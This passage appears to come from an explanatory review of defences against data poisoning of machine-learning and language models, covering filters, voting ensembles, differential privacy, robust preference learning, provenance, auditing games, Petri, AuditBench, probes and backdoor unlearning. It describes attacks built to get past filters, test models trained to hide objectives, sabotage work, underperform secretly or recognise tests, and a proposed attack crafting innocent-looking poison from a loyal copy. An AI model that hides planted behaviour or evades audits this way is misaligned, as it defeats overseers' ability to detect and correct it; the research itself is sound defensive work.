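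### Removing outliers

Sanitisation means deleting unusual examples before training. For a classifier with two classes, a developer might calculate each class's centre and discard any example that lies too far from the centre of its class.

Even if such a filter stops every known attack, a cleverer one might pass it. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore calculated a limit on the damage that any attack could do. Take any fixed model θ, and let s be the number of poisoned examples per clean one. The limit is

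U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + s · (largest loss of θ on any example the filter allows)

Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so the trained model's total loss can't be higher than that of any other model θ. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean data alone can't be higher than θ's total loss. Each θ therefore sets an upper limit on the trained model's loss on the clean data, and the developer looks for the θ that gives the lowest limit.

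Suppose 100 clean numbers lie between −2 and 2, with a mean of 0 and an average squared distance of 1 from that mean. The filter rejects anything outside that range, and an attacker adds ten numbers. With θ = 0, the certificate's limit is 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4. Adding ten 2s would move the mean to 0.18 and raise the average loss on the clean numbers to only 1.03, so the limit holds but is well above the actual loss.

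The certificate is approximate because it assumes that the model does about as well on new data as on its training data, and that the filter doesn't remove clean examples that matter. The second assumption could fail, since the thresholds Steinhardt and colleagues use to illustrate their filters would each discard 30% of the clean data. Calculating the limit also requires a convex loss and a clean dataset, so developers can use it to compare filters in advance but not to vouch for a deployed model.

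Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true centres of the classes. Even when they added 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, no attack they tried pushed the error rate above 4% on handwritten 1s and 7s or on photographs of dogs and fish. The certified limits were 7% and 10%. Film reviews were much easier to attack because text has so many features that an attacker can change a lot without moving far from the centre. Adding 3% poison raised the error rate on the reviews from 12% to 23%.

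A real developer has to estimate the centres from data that may contain poison. When the filter used centres estimated this way, the attack with 30% poison shifted them and raised the error rate on the digits to 40%. The filter still protected the model on the digits with 5% poison or less.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents attacks, including the KKT attack, designed to get past five common filters. Two of the filters measured distance from the class centres. The other three each used a different test, flagging examples that had a high loss, lay far from their nearest neighbours or didn't fit the main patterns in the data. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class.

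The older attacks they tested all failed against these filters. The new attacks placed many poisoned examples close together, so that each had near neighbours and training strongly pushed the model to fit them all. To pass the filters based on centres, the attacker searched only among examples that those filters would accept. With 3% poisoned data, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% for spam detection and from 12% to 29% for film-review classification. If all the poisoned examples pass a filter, every example it discards is clean.

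Stronger regularisation didn't reliably protect models from poisoning, although it limits how far a single example can move a model. Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation can make a model more vulnerable, because the model becomes less able to fit both the poisoned examples and the clean data.

Both papers measured lost accuracy. The certificate limits the average loss, so it does little to rule out a planted preference. A model could treat one small group of inputs exactly as the attacker wants and stay well below a certified error rate of 7%. Outlier filters also have trouble with preferences, because a sentence that praises a phone isn't unusual. The filters based on numerical summaries of text stopped none of the Phantom Transfer attacks.

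### Letting separate models vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), the developer splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each part and lets the models vote on every answer. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content, so an attacker who adds one example changes only one part and at most one vote per answer. This limit holds whatever the poisoned example looks like.

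Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 for an answer. If an attacker adds 19 examples and each changes one vote, the answer still wins 51 to 49. A twentieth example could produce a tie, which the method settles by a fixed order of the answers. The guarantee therefore covers any 19 added examples, whatever they contain, or any 20 if the tie-break favours the original answer. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, so the guarantee covers only half as many alterations.

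The guarantee is largest, at about k/2, when all the models agree. A larger k can give more protection, but it leaves each model with less data. The table shows results for three image datasets with 39,000 to 60,000 training examples each. The last column gives the number of examples that could be added or removed while the answers for at least half of the test images provably stayed the same.

| Images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Examples withstood |
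|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| Animals and vehicles | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Animals and vehicles | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Using more parts lowered both the accuracy and the guarantee on the harder images. Nine poisoned examples out of 50,000 is only 0.018%.

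It may be difficult to do much better than partition-and-vote with the same kind of guarantee. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, the method is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the separate models learn as efficiently as possible from their data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that partition-and-vote's guarantee also extends to backdoors planted through training data.

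To withstand the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the pretraining experiments, a language model developer would need about 500 models that all agreed. If these models split the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in those experiments, each would get about 520 million, enough for a model with 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The total amount of training data wouldn't increase, but every question would have to go to 500 weak models.

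Free text also makes votes hard to count. Two models can recommend the same phone in different words, and a simple vote would treat these as different answers. The models could vote on each token instead, but a 200-token answer would then need 200 votes, and one close vote could let an attacker change everything after it.

Votes on questions of preference are likely to be close. If two phones are equally good, 100 clean models might split 52 to 48. The guarantee then holds against one added example, or two if ties go to the phone that was ahead. It is strongest on questions with a clear answer, where a planted preference would have the least effect.

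The method fits reward models better, because comparing two answers is already a two-way choice. Levine and Feizi also have a version for attackers who can change only labels, which trains every model on all the images without their labels and divides only the labels among the models. On the animals and vehicles, 1,000 models trained this way were 89.0% accurate, and at least half of the answers could withstand 392 flipped labels. A developer could start many reward models from one trusted language model and give each a separate share of the human comparisons. The guarantee would cover the reward models' individual comparisons, but not the language model later trained on the winning answers.

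### Limiting the influence of each example

Differential privacy lets a developer train on personal data without revealing much about any one person. The developer adds random noise during training, so changing a single record has little effect on which model comes out. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) showed that this also limits poisoning.

For two datasets that differ in one example, ε-differential privacy requires that the probability of any outcome differ by a factor of at most e^ε. Changing k examples can therefore multiply a probability by at most e^(kε):

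P(outcome after k changes) ≤ e^(kε) · P(outcome with clean data)

The outcome can be any property of the trained model, including a preference. Suppose 1% of clean training runs produce a model that favours a certain brand, and ε is 0.1. An attacker who changes ten examples can raise that share to at most 2.7%. With 47 changed examples, the limit is above 100% and no longer provides any guarantee.

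The same reasoning applies to strict model-targeted poisoning. To reduce the expected squared distance from a target model by a factor τ, an attacker must change at least (1/ε) · log τ examples. When ε is 0.1, cutting that distance to a tenth takes at least 24 examples. Some systems use a looser form of differential privacy that allows a small probability of failure. Under that form, the theorem no longer rules out an attack that reaches the target exactly.

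The experiments used small regression models. One attack aimed at a chosen set of parameters. In another, the attacker tried to make a model rate a poor wine highly and made good progress by altering the data for 100 of 1,598 wines, or 6.3%. Attacks generally achieved less than the theorem allowed. Ma, Zhu and Hsu couldn't tell whether the theorem overestimates what attacks can achieve or their attacks were too weak.

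To stop 250 poisoned documents from more than doubling the chance of a behaviour, a developer would need an ε of about 0.0028. A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes it harder for the model to learn anything from the data. The limit applies to useful documents as much as to poisoned ones, so it also makes it harder to teach the model facts and skills that only a few documents contain.

### Robust learning from preferences

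People who compare answers make mistakes, so researchers have designed training methods that tolerate wrong labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label in a preference dataset has the same known probability q of being flipped. For a recorded pair, let L be the ordinary DPO loss and L′ the loss with the two answers swapped. Their method minimises

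[(1 − q) · L − q · L′] / (1 − 2q)

The subtracted term cancels the average effect of the flips, so the expected loss is the same as with correct labels. For log-linear models trained on data that cover the possible answers well, they proved that the error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q). Matching the guarantee for clean data therefore takes 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many pairs, about 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are wrong and 25 times when 40% are.

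In one experiment, they trained a small language model to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the labels at random. Reviews from ordinary DPO scored 0.88 on average, while those from robust DPO scored 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. On a dialogue task, with q set to 10%, robust DPO improved a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate by 51.2% over the starting model. Ordinary DPO improved it by 45.8%, and an older method, which softens the labels, improved it by 39.2%.

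Correcting for random label flips can strengthen an attack, because an attacker chooses which labels to flip. Suppose 40 comparisons bear on a brand, and answers that mention it win 20 of them. An attacker flips ten of the losses, so the brand now wins 30 of 40, and ordinary training learns a preference of 75%. Robust training that assumes 10% of labels were flipped at random (q = 10%) instead learns (0.75 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 81%. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their method pushes harder than ordinary DPO in the wrong direction on a flipped pair. The method works because correct pairs outnumber flipped ones, which may be true of a whole dataset but false for the few pairs about one product.

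Research on corruption-robust learning assumes that an attacker chose which comparisons to alter, up to a certain share of the data. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) applies this assumption to human preferences. The general approach is to consider every reward function that could be right given that some of the data are false, then choose the policy that does best in the worst of these cases. This policy is guaranteed to come close to the best possible reward, within a margin that depends on how much of the data the attacker altered. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) addresses the same problem for several agents that learn together.

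If answer A won 60 of 100 comparisons and an attacker may have flipped up to five, A's true count is between 55 and 65, so it wins either way. If the attacker may have flipped up to 15, the true count is between 45 and 75, and we can't tell from the data whether A won.

Rare topics will usually be in the second position. An allowance of 0.5% in a dataset of 44,000 pairs is 220 pairs, which could include all 40 comparisons about the brand. The guarantee also concerns total reward, so if one request in 10,000 is about phones, a model could answer all of those as the attacker wants and lose almost no reward on average.

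### Screening by language models

Unlike older filters, language models can read training examples for meaning, and researchers have tried using them to detect planted preferences several times. The results depended on how openly the examples expressed the preference. ChatGPT caught nearly all the poison that criticised Joe Biden but did no better than chance on the poison that praised him, and the original judges caught very little of Phantom Transfer's poison.

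False alarms matter because poison is rare. Suppose a screener catches 80% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a dataset of 52,000 examples with 52 poisoned, it would flag about 42 poisoned examples and 520 clean ones. A developer could discard all 562 with little loss, leaving ten poisoned examples, fewer than the 26 that were enough to make a quarter of a model's answers about Biden negative. But someone who wanted to know whether an attack had occurred would have to find the 42 among the 562. When an attack targets preferences, many of the false alarms would also be honest opinions, and deleting all strong criticism of a politician would itself bias the model.

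An attacker who can run the same screener as the defender can keep rewriting the poison until it passes, much as Koh and colleagues searched only among examples that their filters accepted. For this reason, Forethought suggests that AI companies might restrict information about their filtering methods. Steinhardt and colleagues instead assume, as is common in computer security, that a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy, because a determined attacker can often work out the details.

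A company can restrict access to its filter and still test it against people who have full access. This testing matters because a filter that works only while its design is secret would be a weak defence against insiders. Forethought proposes exercises of this kind, in which one team settles on its filters and audits and another tries to get poison past them. The attackers first add large amounts of data, then practise against the filters, and finally get access to the half-trained model. The defenders then get a chance to respond.

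### Records of origin and limits on sources

A provenance record shows where each training example came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Dataset maintainers added simple checks of this kind after the research on expired web addresses. These checks would reveal a replaced image, but they would not catch a biased review that hasn't changed since its author posted it.

The tamper-proof record that Forethought proposes is mainly meant to stop an attacker from adding data without a trace. It would also help with later testing, because an auditor who noticed that a model favoured one person could search the data for the cause.

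Forethought recommends special caution with data that appear while training is under way. An attacker with access to a half-trained model could secretly train a copy to be loyal to someone and measure how its parameters changed. They could then look for innocent-looking data that would push the original model in the same direction. This would be model-targeted poisoning in the strict sense, with the loyal copy as the target model. Forethought raises this attack as a research question and does not claim that anyone has carried it out. A company could make the attack harder by accepting such data only after checking who produced them and how.

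With records, developers can also limit how much data any one source contributes. This should work best against attacks that depend on the poison's share of the data, such as Phantom Transfer, which a developer could weaken by using data from several unrelated models. Baumgärtner and colleagues similarly recommend using different data sources for the reward model and the language model.

A limit on total share would do nothing against 250 documents in a pretraining set, because they can be less than a millionth of the clean documents. Limits within a topic would be more useful. In the earlier example, 100 added pairs about a brand outweighed 40 clean ones. If no contributor could supply more than five pairs about any one brand, the attacker would need 20 accounts to add those 100, which is more work. How well the limit works would still depend on how well the developer can tell that several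 accounts or sites belong to the same actor.

### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Most filters examine one example at a time, but a preference may show only in a pattern across many. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, look for such patterns in preference data before training. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. For each pair of answers, they compare the features active in the preferred answer with those active in the rejected one. They then group related features and look for kinds of request where answers systematically win because of a certain feature.

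They tested the predictions by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Dolci, a public preference dataset. For features that the data favoured overall, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much each feature changed (R² = 0.9). For particular kinds of request, the figure was 58%.

The method also found problems that nobody had planted. It predicted that Dolci would teach models to comply with unsafe requests, and after training the model refused fewer of them. The narrower patterns included invented web links in answers on sensitive subjects and flattering replies to people with speculative ideas about physics.

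The lower figure for particular requests matters for poisoning because planted preferences often concern one topic. Bhalla and colleagues attribute it partly to the groups of data involved, which often make up only about 0.1% of the total and may not noticeably change the model. But in instruction tuning, poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough to make 40% of a model's answers about Biden negative.

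In a separate experiment, they deliberately planted traits such as overconfidence, cheerfulness and a habit of bringing up goblins. They altered the answers to 5% of the requests in the fine-tuning data and added preference pairs for 5% of the requests in the preference data. They then tried four ways to stop the model from learning the trait:

- Token filtering leaves out the words that express the trait.
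- Reward shaping subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to how strongly an answer shows the trait. If poisoned pairs have given brand mentions a bonus of 1.8, a penalty of the same size cancels it.
- Activation steering pushes the model's internal activity towards the trait during training, so that the model doesn't need to learn it.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to show the trait to the training requests, and removes it when training is over. The model can then attribute the trait to the instruction.

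Inoculation prompting reverses the trick behind the poisoned answers about Biden, where the attacker removed the instruction from the training data.

All four methods reduced the planted traits, although token filtering was less reliable for traits that don't depend on particular words. This is direct evidence that changing the training method can block a planted behaviour. But the researchers knew which trait they had planted and used separate examples of it to build their detectors. A developer who suspects an attack but doesn't know which brand it involves would first have to identify the brand.

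The methods were also less effective on narrow behaviours. The researchers reported the best result from any method for four of the patterns they had found in Dolci, and only the drop in invented links was statistically reliable. Even after they removed examples of one kind of objectionable fan fiction from the preference data, training made the model somewhat more willing to write it. They suggest that the model had already learned to write it from a larger group of examples in the fine-tuning data, and that other examples in the preference data then strengthened this tendency.

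## Defences that examine or repair the trained model

A developer whose filters missed the poison can still look for the planted behaviour in the finished model. The simplest test for a planted preference is to ask the model many questions about the suspected entity and compare its answers with a clean model's. The clean model could be a copy saved before training on the suspicious data, or a similar model trained without that data.

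The tester should also ask both models about similar entities. Suppose the questions are about whether to buy various phones, and the models recommend them this often:

| | Suspect model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Brand A | 60% | 45% |
| Similar brands | 50% | 48% |

The suspect model recommends brand A 15 percentage points more often than the clean model does. It also recommends the similar brands 2 points more often, so only 13 points of the increase are specific to brand A. If each recommendation rate is measured on 100 questions, this 13-point difference has a standard error of about 10 points and could easily be due to chance. With 400 questions per rate, the standard error falls to about 5 points, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

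In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained models to give biased medical answers, such as diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis. They then tested the models with matched questions, which described cases that differed only in whether the relevant feature was present. A model with a bias about women should give the diagnosis often when the patient is a woman and rarely otherwise, whereas a model that gives it to everyone has a different problem.

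### Too many suspects

A developer who doesn't know the target may have to test hundreds of brands, politicians and countries. If 200 of them are unaffected and the test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, it will wrongly flag about ten. If the attacker targeted one other entity and the test has an 80% chance of catching it, the developer gets a list of about 11 names, at most one of which is right.

A second, independent test with the same false-alarm rate would cut the ten false alarms to an average of 0.5. If each test caught the real target 80% of the time, both would flag it only 64% of the time. But the developer can ask many more questions about each entity when testing 11 instead of 201, so the second test can be more sensitive.

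The alternative is a stricter first test, with a false-alarm rate of 0.025% for each entity to keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%. Catching the target 80% of the time would then take about 2.6 times as many questions about every entity.

The second test needs new questions, because reusing the old ones may repeat the first test's errors. Even new questions won't remove every false alarm. If a company had a scandal after the clean model's training data ended, the two models will keep giving different answers about the company, even though nobody poisoned either model. Searching the training data for the flagged names would provide a different kind of evidence.

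The list of suspects may also omit the actual principal. Lamerton and Roger found that audits seldom distinguished loyal models from ordinary ones when the auditors didn't know the principal.

### The auditing game

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden objective and other teams try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game with four human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective.

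The model had learned to exploit reward models' biases and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt it from an openly available model. They used the original training documents, which describe 52 supposed biases, such as favouring answers that end with film recommendations. The rebuilt model also exploited biases that were described in the documents but that it had never been trained to exploit, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

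Talking to the model revealed little about its biases. In the original game, an auditor could sometimes get past the model's training by having it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person. This revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of samples, while having the model write the user's next message did so in 1.2%. Both methods almost always failed on the rebuilt model.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an AI agent playing the same game found the objective in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fix on an early guess, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity were both key to winning, so a customer who can only chat with a model would be at a serious disadvantage. The researchers had used this game while developing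 the agent, which may have inflated its results.

### Audits by language models

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, the automated auditor that scored Phantom Transfer's models about the same as a clean one. A researcher gives it short descriptions of situations to explore. For each one, a language model invents a scenario, plays the user, simulates any tools and adapts to the tested model's replies. Another model scores the transcripts for traits such as deception, and people read the most worrying ones.

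In a first trial, Anthropic ran Petri on 14 leading models with 111 of these descriptions. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic warned that 111 descriptions weren't enough to explore many unusual behaviours. The behaviours it listed didn't include favouring a company or politician. A researcher can write descriptions to test for that, but would again need some idea of which ones to ask about.

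Average scores can also hide a planted behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide the sabotage. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor who used them classified all five models correctly within two hours. Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but it was lost among thousands of conversations, many of which showed minor misbehaviour. A preference that affects only one topic could easily be missed in the same way.

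This experiment also shows why the clean model has to be closely matched. The two harmless models misbehaved noticeably more than the public version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a tester who could compare against only the public version might have suspected all five models.

Models may behave differently if they recognise a test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how hard it was to tell Petri's conversations from real use. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised the average realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%. Petri's third version has an add-on that runs tests with the model's real system prompt and surrounding software. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI company.

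AuditBench compares auditing tools on 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and has been trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigates each model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right. The table shows the agent's success rate with some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
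|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Starting the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, another language model wrote a large variety of prompts for the agent. Without these prompts, the methods were no better than ordinary chat. Pushing the models towards honesty did more harm than good, because they often falsely admitted to misbehaviour.

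Having a model write the user's messages can reveal a target that nobody suspected. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When these models wrote the user's messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to the right answer in 29 of 32 attempts.

That result comes from models with the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The rate fell to 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models. The benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly accuse a clean model, since none of the 56 models was clean.

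### Reading a model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. A simple one multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. Researchers reported on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in 2024 that simple probes could detect when models with backdoors were about to behave dangerously. A probe can run while people use the model, so it might catch a backdoor whose trigger no tester thought of. It's less clear what pattern of activations would reveal that a model mildly prefers one brand.

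Another method compares activations before and after fine-tuning, and doesn't require a suspect. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on the same 10,000 pieces of web text. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

δ = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before)

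The web text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, but δ still carried traces of the fine-tuning. The researchers identified the words that δ makes more likely, and also added δ to the model's activations to see what the model would write. One model had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. The words identified for that model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", which made the preference easy to detect even though no reader could have found it in the training data.

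They then gave these results to an AI agent that investigated 33 fine-tuned models. With up to five questions, the agent identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with up to 50 questions.

The method works best when the fine-tuning data all concern one subject. In one set of experiments, the models trained on 40,000 documents that taught a false fact. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents made the traces much weaker, and when 40,000 were added, the agents on average named no more than the general subject. In most poisoning attacks, the poison is a small part of a varied dataset, so this method would probably miss it. It's better suited to checking a downloaded model that someone may have fine-tuned only to plant a behaviour.

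In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of variants of one model, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single add-on that makes each variant report what it has learned. A developer can then attach the add-on to a new variant and ask about its hidden behaviour. On AuditBench, an agent with this tool succeeded 59% of the time. The researchers compare this with 53% for the next-best tool, but the plain-text method in the table above reached 58%.

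The reports weren't reliable enough to use alone. When the researchers applied the add-on to two models that secretly underperformed on tests, 33.0% of the answers mentioned such behaviour, compared with 15.8% of the answers from models with other hidden behaviours. When they applied it to the rebuilt model from the auditing game, it revealed 16 of the 52 biases but never the objective behind them.

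The add-on also works less well if the behaviour was already in the model from which the developer made the variants. In two tests, the rate of correct reports fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. This would make poison from pretraining harder to find, because every variant would inherit it.

All these success rates come from models that researchers built as test cases, and Wang and colleagues found that how the models are built affects the results. In one published collection, training had badly damaged the models' ability to explain their reasoning. Retraining them with DPO repaired much of the damage, and the models whose general abilities improved most also became easier to read with a standard tool that translates activations into words. So an audit can fail on a damaged test model and still work on a realistic one. Narrow fine-tuning causes the opposite error, because the traces it leaves make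 some test models too easy to audit.

### When more training helps

The easiest repair is to train the model further on clean data. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, showed that this can fail. According to a summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), some backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

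Newer models can be just as resistant. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and several backdoors each. In a control run on about 84 million tokens of clean text, the backdoors remained as active as before. Planted preferences for companies, by contrast, mostly faded after instruction tuning.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) concludes that how an attacker trains a backdoor can also affect whether it survives later harmless training. The earlier experiment on coding agents, which compared different forms of poison, also suggested this. A developer therefore can't assume that a given amount of clean training will remove a backdoor.

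### Unlearning

If the developer knows the trigger, they can train the model to ignore it. One common method reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on poisoned examples. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) points out that this often leaves the trigger active but with a different effect. For example, a classifier that used to label every text containing the trigger as positive might start to label them all as negative. The attack success rate would fall to zero, even though the trigger still controlled the label.

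The paper proposes a form of regularisation instead. The developer makes pairs of inputs that are identical except for the trigger, and trains the model to make the same prediction and have similar internal activity for both. Ordinary regularisation penalties that keep parameters small can't replace this method, because they made hidden preferences transfer more strongly.

A developer could try the same training against a planted preference, using pairs of questions that differ only in the brand name. But this would also discourage justified differences, such as a more favourable answer about battery life for a phone with a better battery. Training on balanced examples about the brand would be safer, although someone has to decide what counts as balanced.

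Unlearning one backdoor can also remove others that the developer doesn't know about. Bouger and colleagues trained models to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French, as did removing backdoors that changed the text to capitals or lower case. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence stayed almost fully active when others were removed. The researchers found that removing one backdoor tends to suppress another when both require similar changes to the model's activations.

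In a defence called defensive poisoning, the developer plants a harmless backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to unlearn it. Huang and colleagues tested this in 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model that used tools as an agent. Planting the new backdoor alone erased the attacker's backdoor about 56% of the time. In other cases the old backdoor survived at least partly, or its trigger began to set off the new behaviour. After the unlearning step, the old attack worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

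Attackers can make this harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four backdoors, planting a new one erased the old ones only about 36% of the time, but unlearning the new one still brought the old ones below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. The old and new triggers came from the same short list of types, such as place names and languages. When the two triggers shared a type, the old backdoor never survived intact. A real attacker might use a type that isn't on the defender's list.

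Repair may also restore a model's normal behaviour without fully removing the attack's effects inside it. Huang and colleagues still found traces of the old trigger in the middle layers of one repaired model that had returned to normal answers.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

A developer who knows when the poison entered training can return to an earlier checkpoint, remove the poisoned data and train again. This is practical if the poison was in the fine-tuning data. If it first appeared 40% of the way through pretraining, the developer has to repeat the remaining 60%, and if it was there from the start, no clean checkpoint exists. The developer also has to find nearly all of the poison, because a small remainder can plant the preference again.

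After any of these repairs, the developer can check for a preference by repeating the comparison with a clean model, but there is no such check for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Huang and colleagues could confirm that their repairs had worked because they had planted the old backdoors themselves.
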